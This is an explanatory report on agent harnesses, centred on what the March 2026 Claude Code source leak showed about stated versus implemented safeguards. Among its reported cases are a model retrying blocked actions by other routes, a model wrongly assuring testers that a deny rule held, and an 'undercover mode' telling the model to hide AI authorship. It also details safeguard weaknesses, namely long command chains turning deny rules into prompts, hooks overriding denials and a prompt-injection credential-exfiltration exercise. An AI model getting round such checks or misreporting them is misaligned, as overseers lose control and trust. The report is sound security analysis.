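# What Exposed Agent Harness Code Shows About Stated and Implemented Safeguards

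## What an agent harness is, and how a safeguard can differ from its description

An agent harness is the software around a language model that lets the model act on a computer. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text; it cannot open a file or run a program. The harness supplies tools for doing these things, controls which of the model's proposed actions may run, carries out the permitted ones and returns the results. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known harnesses for programming. Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

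A harness often runs with the access of the person who started it, so an agent can delete that person's files, read their passwords or send their data elsewhere. Developers therefore build protections into the harness and describe them in documentation, blog posts, policies and system cards (the reports that accompany a new model). A stated safeguard is a protection as the developer describes it, and an implemented safeguard is the mechanism that runs in the version users receive. Few users compare the two, and they usually cannot do so if the product is closed-source.

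### The parts of a harness

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word from the tack of a draught horse to the test harness of software engineering and then to the evaluation harness, which runs an agent on a set of tasks and grades it. An agent harness acts earlier, while the agent is working. De Macedo defines it by four conditions. The system must run a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the outcome. It must give the model tools, and it must manage what enters the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. It must also contain at least one control that works even if the model does not follow its instructions. A program that relies only on instructions to the model fails the last condition, and de Macedo classes it as a demo.

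*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent more briefly as a model plus a harness. It divides the harness into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and the extensions that users add. The smallest harness in the study is about 100 lines long, and its safety subsystem consists of caps on cost and the number of steps. Even those caps would satisfy de Macedo's requirement for a control, so calling something a harness implies very little about its safety.

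The choice of harness also changes what the same model can do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the ratio is rough with so few tasks. The paper also places much of an agent's attack surface, the points at which an outsider can try to interfere, in the harness.

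### One action, from request to result

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file. The harness sends the model this request along with the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions), a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns a tool call, in this case a request to run the project's tests. This call is only text naming a tool and a command, and the command has not yet run on the computer.

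The harness now checks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are small programs that a user or administrator has set to run at this point and that can refuse the call. It then applies the permission rules. If neither the hooks nor the rules decide the outcome, it depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, the harness asks the user to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default for interactive terminal sessions, the harness itself approves read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder. It sends nearly everything else to an approval classifier, a second model that judges the action in the user's place.

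If the call passes, the harness runs the command, in a sandbox if the user has turned one on. It then returns the output, in this example three failing tests, to the model as a new message. According to Anthropic, in auto mode a program on its servers first scans the output for prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or message that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. The model then calls tools to open two files, edit one of them and rerun the tests, and finishes with a written answer. The job takes four rounds, three of them with tool calls.

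The loop continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message in place of the result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. After a safeguard blocks one form of an action, the model may therefore attempt another. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

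### Six kinds of safeguard, from the loosest to the firmest

An instruction to the model is the least binding safeguard. It may appear in the system prompt, the user's message or a project file such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats such files "as context, not enforced configuration". An instruction can also be lost when the harness summarises a long conversation to save space. If a user types "don't push", that boundary exists only in the transcript, and the summary may omit it. Anthropic advises using a deny rule instead when a user needs a hard guarantee.

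An approval classifier is more binding, because the harness enforces its decision regardless of the working model's output. But the classifier is also a model and can be wrong. When Claude Code itself sends a request to the classifier, it removes tool results so that hostile text in a file cannot reach the classifier directly. This does not help when a harmful action looks harmless. The classifier also does not limit what a command can access once approved, so Anthropic calls it "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

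An approval prompt puts a person in the same position. It ranks above the classifier because a user's rule telling Claude Code to ask first still produces a prompt in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of prompts, and that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. The ranking is based on which safeguard can overrule which, so a prompt that the user approves without reading may stop fewer bad actions than the classifier ranked below it.

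A permission rule is a fixed pattern that makes the harness allow an action, block it or ask for approval, without consulting the model. Claude Code checks blocking rules first, then asking rules, then allowing rules, and applies the first one that matches. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) notes that a broad rule against a family of commands therefore also blocks a harmless member of the family that the user has expressly allowed. A rule that names a program matches the command as the model writes it, so it can miss the same program called in another way. For this reason, Anthropic points administrators to the sandbox for network limits that do not depend on a command's wording.

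A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces on access to files and networks. The system blocks forbidden access however a command is worded, and every program the command starts inherits the same restrictions. However, a sandbox restricts only the actions that run inside it. In Claude Code, it covers shell commands. According to Anthropic, the built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead, while hooks and local tool servers run outside it with the user's full access.

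An administrator's policy that users cannot unset ranks highest, although it mainly stops users from changing the other mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code gives these managed settings precedence over every other level, except in a few cases where a stricter value from a lower level still applies. The policy's strength depends on how it is delivered. Anthropic describes settings delivered from its servers as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because a user can bypass them without administrator rights on a device that the organisation does not manage, and there can be a short window on first launch before they load. Device-management software provides stronger enforcement because the operating system can protect the settings file from changes. If an administrator uses the policy to distribute an instruction file, the file's contents are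 still instructions to the model rather than enforced limits.

Anthropic's engineers mainly distinguish safeguards that shape what an agent tends to do (system prompts, classifiers and training) from those that limit what it can do (sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls). Soldani also counts permission rules among the enforced layers, which is correct for the actions that a rule matches. Approval prompts don't fit neatly into either group, because the harness does wait for approval but the limit works only while the user pays attention. An internal exercise at Anthropic shows why the distinction matters. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude Code, among routine set-up steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing anomalous for the model-level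 defences to detect, and only a boundary around the files and the network would have stopped the attack.

### Five ways a description and the code can differ

A discrepancy exists only when a description would lead a reasonable reader to expect something other than what runs. A missing safeguard is therefore not a discrepancy in itself. Barbaste and colleagues describe one harness, Pi, whose developers openly explain why they include no sandbox. Discrepancies can arise in five ways.

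The mechanism may be missing. For example, a vendor might promise on its security page that the harness blocks uploads of private keys when no part of the product looks for them. This is the most serious discrepancy and the hardest to establish, because the check might be in a component that the investigator has not seen.

A mechanism may work only under conditions that its description leaves out. For example, a developer might write that "the sandbox blocks all network access" when it does so on macOS but has no effect on Windows. The missing condition may also appear elsewhere in the documentation. Anthropic states on its permission modes page that blocking rules apply in every mode. Soldani, drawing on another Anthropic page, records an exception for individual accounts on unmanaged machines, where a "mod" (an extension whose code runs inside Claude Code) can approve a call that such a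 rule refuses. Because Anthropic has disclosed this exception, the safeguard matches its full description, but a user who read only the general statement would expect more protection than the product provides.

A description may also imply a limit where the code contains only a request to the model. For instance, "the agent never touches production servers" might be based on a single sentence in the system prompt. Users make the same mistake in their own projects when they believe that an instruction in a project file constrains an agent, which Soldani calls the most persistent category error in current practice. Someone with the full client code can often settle this quickly by checking whether anything besides the model acts on the instruction.

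Other safeguards exist but run only for some users. For example, a developer might announce a scanner for malicious packages that works only on its own staff's accounts. Developers commonly set such limits with a feature flag, a switch that turns code on or off for some users, often from the developer's servers. They can have ordinary reasons for this, such as releasing a change gradually, but the description doesn't match the safeguard if the announcement implies that everyone has it.

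Finally, the code may do something that no document describes. For example, a harness might send its developer a list of the user's installed programs every time it starts. There is then no stated safeguard to test, so a reviewer has to consider what users would have wanted to know. An undescribed function can also be protective.

Code and documentation may appear to disagree only because they date from different months, even if the developer described every version correctly. Soldani counted 63 notes about release-specific behaviour in the Anthropic pages that the handbook cites, spread over roughly 160 releases. Between the handbook's two editions, less than three months apart, Anthropic changed its account of which permission mode certain sub-agents run in, and Soldani had to withdraw a statement as a result.

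### How harness code becomes visible

Some developers publish their harness under an open licence, which gives the best evidence because readers can follow changes over time and build the program themselves. They still have to check that the packaged version matches the public code. Developers of closed products sometimes publish part of their code. Anthropic, for example, has released its sandbox runtime so that outsiders can audit the boundary.

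Other code becomes public by accident. Developers usually compress a program before shipping it, which removes meaningful names and comments, and they keep a debugging file called a source map that links the compressed version to the readable original. If they ship the source map with the product, anyone can reconstruct the source, as happened with Claude Code in March 2026. Such a leak can reveal functions the developer never meant to discuss, but it shows only one version and lacks the internal explanations a reader would need to know which parts were experiments.

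Researchers can also inspect the program that users install. Even when compiled, the program contains readable text, such as messages, setting names and network addresses. Researchers can also run it and watch which files it opens and which servers it contacts. These methods are better for studying particular behaviours than the whole design. Failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that it is absent, because a search can miss a mechanism whose name the compiler removed.

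The last route is to extract the prompts. A harness sends its system prompt with every request, so users can read it by recording the traffic from their own machines. Others ask the model to recite its instructions, which is less reliable because the model can paraphrase or invent them. Both methods reveal only the advisory layer. For example, a prompt that tells the model not to delete files doesn't show whether a rule elsewhere in the harness would stop the deletion. Anthropic provides a command in Claude Code that prints the full lists of what the classifier blocks and allows by default, so users don't need to extract them.

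### What code on the user's machine cannot show

Part of a modern harness runs on the developer's servers. In auto mode, Claude Code can have Anthropic's servers judge an action instead of sending its own request to a classifier. The client code can show this request and how Claude Code handles the result. Claude Code goes back to its own classifier if the server does not review the session, and it denies an action if the server reviews the session but returns no verdict on that action. The client code does not show how the server reaches its verdict or which users have the service, which Anthropic has been extending in stages. The server also scans tool results for prompt injection. When the harness itself runs in the developer's cloud, the user's machine holds even less of the relevant code.

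A reader of leaked code also cannot tell whether a protection behind a feature flag reaches everyone, a test group or nobody. The code shows that the flag exists, and perhaps its default, but the server sets its value for a given user on a given day. Before version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, automated runs with no permission mode set could start in auto mode if they did not fetch feature flags, for example because the user had turned telemetry off. Two users with the same program could therefore start with different protections. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its servers, and sessions that would have used it then start in Manual mode.

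An agent's behaviour depends partly on its model. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports that developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, so the harness affects how the model behaves. The same instruction in the same code may work well with one model and poorly with another, and only tests of the running system can measure the difference.

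## The leaked Claude Code source: permission controls

On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that Anthropic had published the readable source code of Claude Code along with the program. Outsiders could then compare the permission controls of a popular closed-source harness with the company's descriptions. Much of what they found agrees with the documentation, and in places the code is stricter. The main exception is the deny rule, which is supposed to block a command outright but in one situation only led the harness to ask the user for approval.

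### How the code became public

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry for JavaScript programs. Version 2.1.88 of the package contained a source map. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, the map pointed to a complete copy of the original code in Anthropic's cloud storage, which anyone could download as one archive. Bun, the software Anthropic uses to build Claude Code, generates source maps unless a developer turns them off, and nobody had excluded the file from the package. Some commentators first blamed a known bug in Bun. According to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), a programmer's account of the code, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affects a development server for web pages, which Claude Code does not use.

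The archive held about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files, all of it harness code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak did not expose the Claude model's weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the leak involved no sensitive customer data or credentials, and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed them. If so, the normal safeguards let through a debugging file of nearly 60 megabytes. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025 with an early version of the tool, and InfoQ describes the 2026 leak as reportedly the third of its kind.

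Opinions differed on how much the leak added. Anyone could already read the compressed JavaScript, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the prompts were in the program as plain text. The archive added the original names, the division into modules and the developers' comments. The comments are the most useful for comparing stated and implemented safeguards, because they often give the reason for a design. One that AkitaOnRails found records 1,279 sessions in which an automatic step had failed more than 50 times in a row, wasting about 250,000 requests a day. The developers then capped consecutive failures at three, and the compressed program would have shown that cap but not the reason for it.

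### Takedowns and rewrites

Copies of the leaked code reached GitHub within hours. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice claiming that all or most of the forks (copies made by other users) infringed as much as the main repository, so GitHub removed the whole network of about 8,100 repositories. The next day, according to AkitaOnRails, Anthropic asked GitHub to restore everything except one repository and 96 named forks. Anthropic said the wider removal was an accident, according to a TechCrunch report that The Slop, a self-described AI newsroom, lists among its sources.

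Other developers rewrote the program instead of copying it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reports that Sigrid Jin, a student at the University of British Columbia, and Yeachan Heo did so in a few hours with ten AI agents. Claw-Code, a rewrite in Python and Rust, had more than 142,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub by 2 April.

Claw-Code's developers present it as independent work. In a strict "clean room" rewrite, one group studies the original and writes a specification, and a second group that has never seen the original builds from that specification. Claw-Code's developers acknowledge that they studied the exposed code directly and checked their version against a local archive of it, so AkitaOnRails calls the result an inspired reimplementation. Copyright covers a program's specific text but not its general design, so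 takedown notices could remove copies but could not make the design secret again. Verbatim copies also stayed in use, and Barbaste and colleagues relied on a circulated snapshot for their July account of Claude Code.

### Rules, a classifier and a prompt

That study describes the permission system as three layers: permission rules, then an approval classifier, then an approval prompt for whatever the first two leave undecided.

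Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, as it stood in May 2026, describes the rules and the prompt as features of every installation. It mentions a classifier only indirectly, listing "background safety checks" as part of auto mode, which was then a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, Claude Code was showing some users a message in late March that auto mode was unavailable for their plan, and Max subscribers gained access only on 16 April. Many people who ran the leaked version therefore had only two of the three layers, the rules and the prompt. Someone who counted the layers in the source would have overestimated the protection of an ordinary session, even though Anthropic's page described it correctly.

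In Claude Code, an allow rule applies to a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either matches. Claude Code also splits a chain of shell commands into its parts, so permission for one command does not extend to the commands after it. On the same page, Anthropic warns that rules about a command's arguments are fragile, and that a deny rule for a file does not stop a script from opening the file itself, so deny rules are not a complete barrier.

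By November 2026, Anthropic was documenting a further step for developers who build on the harness, in which a function they supply decides any action that the hooks, rules and permission mode leave undecided. Hooks, deny rules and this function can each block an action. A deny rule is therefore one of the few points where the harness can refuse an action without consulting anyone, so a fault in a deny rule matters more than one in an allow rule.

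### Background agents and repeated refusals

An agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which is a separate run of the model with its own task. In the leaked code, a sub-agent working in the foreground can still show the user an approval prompt, but one working in the background cannot, so the harness refuses any action that would have needed approval. This is the cautious choice when no user is watching. The sub-agent section of Anthropic's permissions page covers only which sub-agents Claude may start, so the code protects users more than a reader of that page would expect. The page does describe a mode that applies the same principle to a whole session, refusing every tool the user has not approved in advance.

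Claude Code also counts refusals, and after a certain number in one session it stops deciding automatically and asks the user. Barbaste and colleagues give the threshold only as "N" and report that each background agent keeps its own count. Repeated refusals can mean that the classifier has misclassified a legitimate task or that the model keeps trying to get around a block, and a person can often tell which. For a background agent, though, asking the user would presumably lead to another refusal.

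Anthropic soon made denials easier to see. From 1 April, auto mode notified users of each denied command and kept a list of them to retry, according to Anthropic's changelog. Administrators could also attach a program that runs after every denial by the classifier.

### The optional sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues found that users have to turn on the sandbox in the leaked code. This matches Anthropic's documentation, which presents the sandbox as a separate layer to enable and gives users no basis for assuming that every session runs in one.

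Turning the sandbox on did not guarantee that it ran. If the sandbox could not start, Claude Code carried on without it by default. Six days before the leak, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code exit instead. In April, Anthropic fixed two faults that affected sessions with a working sandbox. The first fix restored a Linux component that blocks certain connections between programs on the same machine. The second stopped Claude Code from running some commands outside the sandbox without asking. Anthropic did not record when either fault began, so version 2.1.88 may have had one, both or neither.

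### A deny rule that became a question

The clearest mismatch concerns long chains of commands. Anthropic tells users that deny rules "always take precedence", and SecurityWeek describes them as hard blocks. A user who blocked a program would expect it to be blocked anywhere in a chain.

*Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026), by Adversa AI, a security company that read the leaked source, reports that Claude Code did not always enforce its deny rules on chains of commands. Claude Code normally split a chain into its parts and checked each one. If the chain had more than a fixed number of parts, the harness skipped these checks, including the deny rules, and returned "ask". Adversa confirmed this on the running program, which refused a blocked command issued alone but asked the user whether to proceed when the same command was part of a very long chain.

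The failure was only partly silent, although Adversa AI calls it silent. The prompt included a notice that the command had too many parts "to safety-check individually", but did not mention that the user had a rule against one of those parts. An attentive user could still have refused, but would have had no particular reason to, and users approve nearly all prompts. In the first test, Claude had also generated an assurance to the testers that the rule applied "regardless of what other commands are chained with it". Anthropic's developers did not write that assurance, so it is a poor guide to what the harness does.

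The developers added the limit because checking every part of a complicated command had frozen the interface, a problem recorded in an internal ticket. They wrote in a code comment that legitimate users do not write such long commands, and described the fallback as a "safe default, we can't prove safety, so we prompt". This reasoning works for a command that no rule covers, because asking is stricter than allowing. But the comment does not address commands that the user has forbidden, for which asking is weaker than blocking.

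Critics replied that people rarely write such chains but a model can, for example by following hostile text in a project's instruction file. They also objected that asking for permission gives no protection if no one is there to answer. Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the data-security company Bonfy.AI, made this argument to IT Brief New Zealand about systems that approve actions automatically, and called for controls independent of the agent. His company has an interest in that conclusion, but his point about automatic approval is sound.

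The harm the fallback could do depended on the type of session. In a background sub-agent, the approval prompt would have become a refusal, so the command would not have run. The danger was greater in the mode that skips approval prompts. On 9 April Anthropic fixed a fault that let chained commands bypass prompts that should have appeared even in that mode and in auto mode. The entry for that fix does not mention the length limit, but it makes the critics' concern more credible for those two modes. The model refused some obviously malicious commands during Adversa's tests, according to SecurityWeek, but Adversa warned that an instruction resembling an ordinary build step could get past it.

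Adversa AI concludes more broadly that agent developers will skip security checks because each check uses tokens, the units in which they pay for running a model. Its own evidence does not support this. The ticket concerned a frozen interface, and Adversa describes comparing a command with deny rules as text matching that takes little compute. One of its proposed fixes, comparing every part of a command with the deny rules first and limiting only the slower analysis that follows, would have kept the speed and still blocked denied commands. Elsewhere in the article, Adversa is more generous to the developers, calling the limit "a reasonable performance fix" that failed to allow for how agents differ from people.

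The leaked source also contained a newer parser, the component that breaks a command into parts. According to Adversa AI, this parser checked deny rules before falling back to asking the user, so a forbidden command would have stayed forbidden in a chain of any length. Adversa reports that Anthropic enabled the parser in some internal builds but not in public ones. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* relays the same finding from The Register, so it is not independent confirmation. The parser's existence is well supported because Adversa could read its code, but it is harder to establish from source code who at Anthropic was running it. If Adversa is right, Anthropic's description of deny rules fitted the newer parser better than the one its customers had.

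### When Anthropic fixed it

On 4 April Adversa AI added a note saying that Anthropic had "seemingly" fixed the problem in version 2.1.90. It matched the fix to the phrase "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation" in the release notes and did not mention rerunning its test. The Slop repeated the version number.

The release notes do not support this. Anthropic's changelog contains the phrase under version 2.1.90, dated 1 April, but in a line about the PowerShell tool, an optional Windows preview that Anthropic had introduced six days earlier. Adversa tested a failure in the Bash tool, which runs ordinary shell commands. A command that the harness cannot parse is also a different problem from one that is too long to check. On 9 April Anthropic fixed a bug that had turned Bash deny rules into prompts, but only for certain commands that change folder partway through.

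No entry for versions 2.1.89 through 2.1.114 mentions the length limit, and Anthropic does not appear to have issued a security advisory about it. Version 2.1.90 may have included an unrecorded fix, or the fix may have come later. Administrators who treat 2.1.90 as the first safe version are relying on Adversa's interpretation of a line about a different tool.

The changelog does show that deny rules had other weaknesses. In 17 days Anthropic recorded five separate repairs to them:

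| Date in 2026 | Version | Fault that Anthropic repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 2.1.90 | PowerShell deny rules weakened when the harness could not parse a command |
| 9 April | 2.1.98 | Bash deny rules became prompts for some chains that change folder |
| 10 April | 2.1.101 | A hook could turn a denial into a prompt |
| 15 April | 2.1.110 | The harness did not recheck an action against deny rules after a hook had altered it |
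| 17 April | 2.1.113 | Bash deny rules missed commands that certain other programs start |

Like the length limit, at least two of these produced a prompt where the user had asked for a block, though each had a different cause. A harness that can reach a decision by several routes has to apply the deny rule on all of them, and Anthropic was still finding routes where the rule was not applied. Classmethod (2026), a technology company's notes on version 2.1.214, lists numerous further changes to permission checks in July, including a fix to make Bash checks fail closed, so that a command no longer goes through when its check cannot finish.

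### Staff builds and public builds

The leaked source contained code for Anthropic's employees that customers never received. According to AkitaOnRails, the program checks whether the user is an employee and, if so, unlocks internal tools, access to test servers and a way to change the configuration during a session. When Anthropic builds the public version, it sets this check to always fail, and the build software then deletes the code that depends on it passing. AkitaOnRails also counts 44 flags for unreleased features that Anthropic disables in the same way.

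Readers who assume that customers run every function in the leaked source will misunderstand the installed program. Anthropic removes some code when it builds the public version, and an investigator can confirm that the code is missing by inspecting the program. But if a feature depends on a flag that Anthropic sets from its servers, the investigator can't tell from the program alone whether customers run it.

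Adversa AI concludes that Anthropic's internal builds are more secure than the ones customers receive. Its evidence is the newer parser, which would indeed have been stricter. The other differences don't support that conclusion. A tool for changing the configuration during a session gives staff more power without adding protection, and the staff check also controls a mode that conceals the AI's authorship in public projects. Anthropic may also have tried the parser on its own employees first because a fault could block legitimate work for every customer. The delay is easier to criticise from the point when the company knew that the older parser could skip deny rules. The code comment suggests that the developers knew about this limit but did not see it as a weakness.

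### One version of one product

The changelog lists 18 Claude Code releases between 1 and 18 April, after the leak. Several of them altered permission checks, so a mismatch between the leaked code and later documentation may only reflect their different dates. For example, Anthropic's May documentation states that a rule allowing the file-search command `find` does not cover the forms of it that delete files or run other programs. Anthropic introduced that restriction only on 17 April. The leaked version, 2.1.88, therefore lacks it, but Anthropic may never have claimed otherwise for that version.

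According to the May page, a hook cannot override a deny rule, but until 10 April a hook could turn a denial into a prompt. The leaked version broke this promise if Anthropic was already making it in March, but not if Anthropic added it along with the fix. Only a copy of the page from March would show which happened. The discrepancy over the length limit is less doubtful, because Claude Code's deny rules were already meant to block commands in March, and Adversa tested the program customers were using at the time.

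The size of the code also makes it hard for readers to rule out faults. AkitaOnRails found a single function of 3,167 lines with twelve levels of nested conditions, and doubts that anyone can review such files with confidence. Adversa found the length limit within days, but many other faults could remain in parts that nobody has read closely. Later versions may be harder to examine because on 17 April Anthropic replaced the bundled JavaScript with a compiled program, without giving a reason in the changelog.

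A fault in Claude Code does not prove that other products share it. Adversa AI asserts that every competing product has the same class of weakness, because they all sort actions into allowed, needing approval and forbidden. Its later research found a weakness common to four command-line agents, but that weakness involved settings inside a downloaded project, not long commands. Anyone can check whether a long command escapes the rules in harnesses such as Codex, whose developers publish the source.

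## Functions users had not been told about

Readers of the leaked source could check Claude Code's permission controls against Anthropic's documentation, but the documentation did not cover some of the other functions they found. *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Kim, 2026), an analysis posted on the day of the leak, describes three of these: concealed authorship, a check for frustrated language, and decoy tools intended to interfere with copying. In June, developers who inspected the installed program found another undocumented function, which had been altering the punctuation of Claude Code's system prompt to mark users of certain proxies.

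### Concealed authorship

When Claude Code saves a change to a project, it normally adds a line naming the model as co-author. It adds a similar footer to pull requests, which are proposed changes to a public project. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, a programmer's blog post, describes a function in the builds used by Anthropic's own staff that removes both. This undercover mode also deletes the model's name and version from the system prompt, so that the model has less information that it could reveal. It adds an instruction to keep certain details out of public messages, including the code names of unreleased models, internal project names, Slack channels and any hint that an AI did the work.

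The mode is on by default. It turns off only if the project's address is on a fixed list of some twenty to thirty private repositories, and it stays on while that check is running. Staff can force it on but not off. According to the blog post, this is because having the mode off at the wrong moment can put a secret into a public history permanently, while having it on unnecessarily only leaves a contribution without a credit line.

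Customers never ran this code, which Anthropic leaves out of the public version. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* does not mention this, so readers could easily conclude that their own copies were hiding Claude's part in their work. The mode mainly affected the maintainers of public projects, who could receive unlabelled AI-written code from Anthropic employees. Some maintainers would want to review such code more sceptically. According to the blog post, Anthropic had not documented the mode anywhere.

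Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment, so the defence of undercover mode comes from the code and from outside readers, many of whom saw it as a way to stop staff from leaking code names. Kim accepted that purpose but objected to the rest of the instruction: "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing."

The code supports Kim's distinction. The normal credit line already substitutes a public model name when Claude Code does not recognise the real one, so Anthropic could have protected its code names while still disclosing AI contributions. Customers can also turn off the credit line in their settings, which leaves maintainers as uninformed as they are about uncredited contributions from Anthropic's staff. But the staff builds conceal AI involvement by default, and the harness instructs the model to write as if no AI were involved.

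The source does not show how often staff used the mode or on which projects. The blog post infers that they routinely contributed AI-written code to public repositories, which is likely given the effort Anthropic put into the mode. The post also says that removing the model's name from the prompt makes the model identify itself less often, but reports no test of this.

### Frustration logging

Claude Code also checked users' messages for signs of annoyance. Scientific American reports that it looked for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and appeared to log that the user had expressed negativity. It used a regular expression, a fixed text pattern, rather than a model to detect these. Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* quotes PC World as saying the tool was "actively watching our chat messages", which makes a word search sound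 more elaborate than it is.

The check presumably applied to ordinary customers, since none of these accounts limits it to Anthropic's staff and Kim spoke of it running at the scale of Claude Code's global usage. The reports present it as a surprise and cite no notice to users. A general statement about collecting usage data might cover it, but few people would infer from that that the program was noting when they swore.

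Kim, an outside developer, interpreted the record as "a product health metric" that would let Anthropic track whether frustration rises or falls between releases. In Kim's view, the record does not change the model's replies, and Anthropic chose a text pattern because running a model over every message would be expensive. Readers can check the claim about replies by tracing how the client code uses the result, but that code does not show what Anthropic does with the record after receiving it.

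Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, was more concerned about that later use. She told Scientific American that a company can collect a signal for one purpose and then move it into other parts of a product, in ways users don't expect or agree to. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. The risk would be greater if Anthropic ever used the record to judge individuals, because the pattern is crude. A programmer who types "this sucks" may be complaining about a bug and be happy with Claude. Such errors matter much less when Anthropic compares releases.

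### Decoy tools

The leaked code could request that Anthropic's servers add definitions of nonexistent tools to the list the model receives. These decoys were meant to interfere with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A competitor that trained a model on conversations containing the decoys would teach it to call tools that don't exist.

The decoy tools depended on a feature flag, so the leaked source does not show who received them, or whether anyone did. Honest customers could have received them as well as people copying the model's output. In principle, the decoys could distract the model or lengthen the prompt, but the code alone cannot show that either happened. In *Claude Code Source Leak*, published by a company that sells code review, Vazquez-Elsayed (2026) cites the decoys, frustration logging and undercover mode as reasons for engineering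 teams to demand more from vendors. The decoys are a weaker reason than the other two, because they don't record anything about the user or mislead anyone who isn't copying the output.

Decoys also depend on secrecy, because copiers would filter out the false tools if Anthropic published a list of them. Anthropic could still have disclosed that it sometimes adds false tools without naming them.

Anthropic does have reason to worry about copying. In *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Freifeld (2026) reports that the company accused Alibaba in a letter of using nearly 25,000 fake accounts to collect over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026. If the accusation is right, the campaign began three weeks after the leak exposed the decoys, so the prospect of spoiled data did not deter Alibaba.

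### The hidden marker

Users can set Claude Code to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's. Companies do this to pass requests through an internal gateway, and researchers do it to study or reroute them. Resellers also use such addresses to supply Claude to people who cannot buy it directly, including people in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models.

When a user had set another address, Claude Code examined it together with the computer's time zone. It then altered the sentence in the system prompt that gives the model the current date. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published the relevant code on 30 June. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, and in this case the message was in the punctuation:

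| What Claude Code detected | Change to the date sentence |
|---|---|
| A time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi | Slashes replaced the hyphens in the date |
| An address on a built-in list of domains | A curly apostrophe replaced the straight one in "Today's" |
| An address containing the name of a Chinese AI developer or service | A second look-alike apostrophe |
| An address that met both of the last two conditions | A third look-alike apostrophe |

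A choice of four apostrophe characters and two date formats gives eight versions of the sentence, enough to encode three yes-or-no answers. Claude Code did not put the address itself into the sentence. The developers had also scrambled the list of domains so that a simple text search of the program would not reveal it.

The list had 147 entries, according to IT之家's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The list covered Chinese companies, AI developers and many services that relay access to Claude. One entry that Thereallo reproduces is "cn". Because the code also matched any address ending in a listed domain, this entry covered everything under China's national domain. Claude Code would therefore have marked an ordinary Chinese firm's private gateway the same way as a reseller's.

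Most users were unaffected, because the function stopped immediately if the user had set no other address. Thereallo's own machine would have produced the normal sentence. A programmer in Berlin who used a listed relay would have triggered the marker, but one in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic would not have. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes the function correctly, but its title is broader than what the function did.

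### Discovery and Anthropic's explanation

The Decoder credits the discovery to a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, who dated the function to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. Thereallo confirmed that the inspected program carried Anthropic's signature, so a third party had not added the code. ChinaTechNews' *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) mentions a separate GitHub report of the mechanism in three June versions. Agentpedia, a site of guides to AI tools, reports that a second developer independently reproduced the finding. Anthropic later confirmed that the marker was real.

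If LegitMichel777's date is correct, Anthropic released the marker two days after the leak, so the version that many people had just read did not contain it. The marker then went unnoticed for almost three months, even though anyone could install and inspect the program.

On X, Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the marker "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. March is slightly earlier than the Reddit date, perhaps because Shihipar was counting work or testing before the release. He added that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker for a while.

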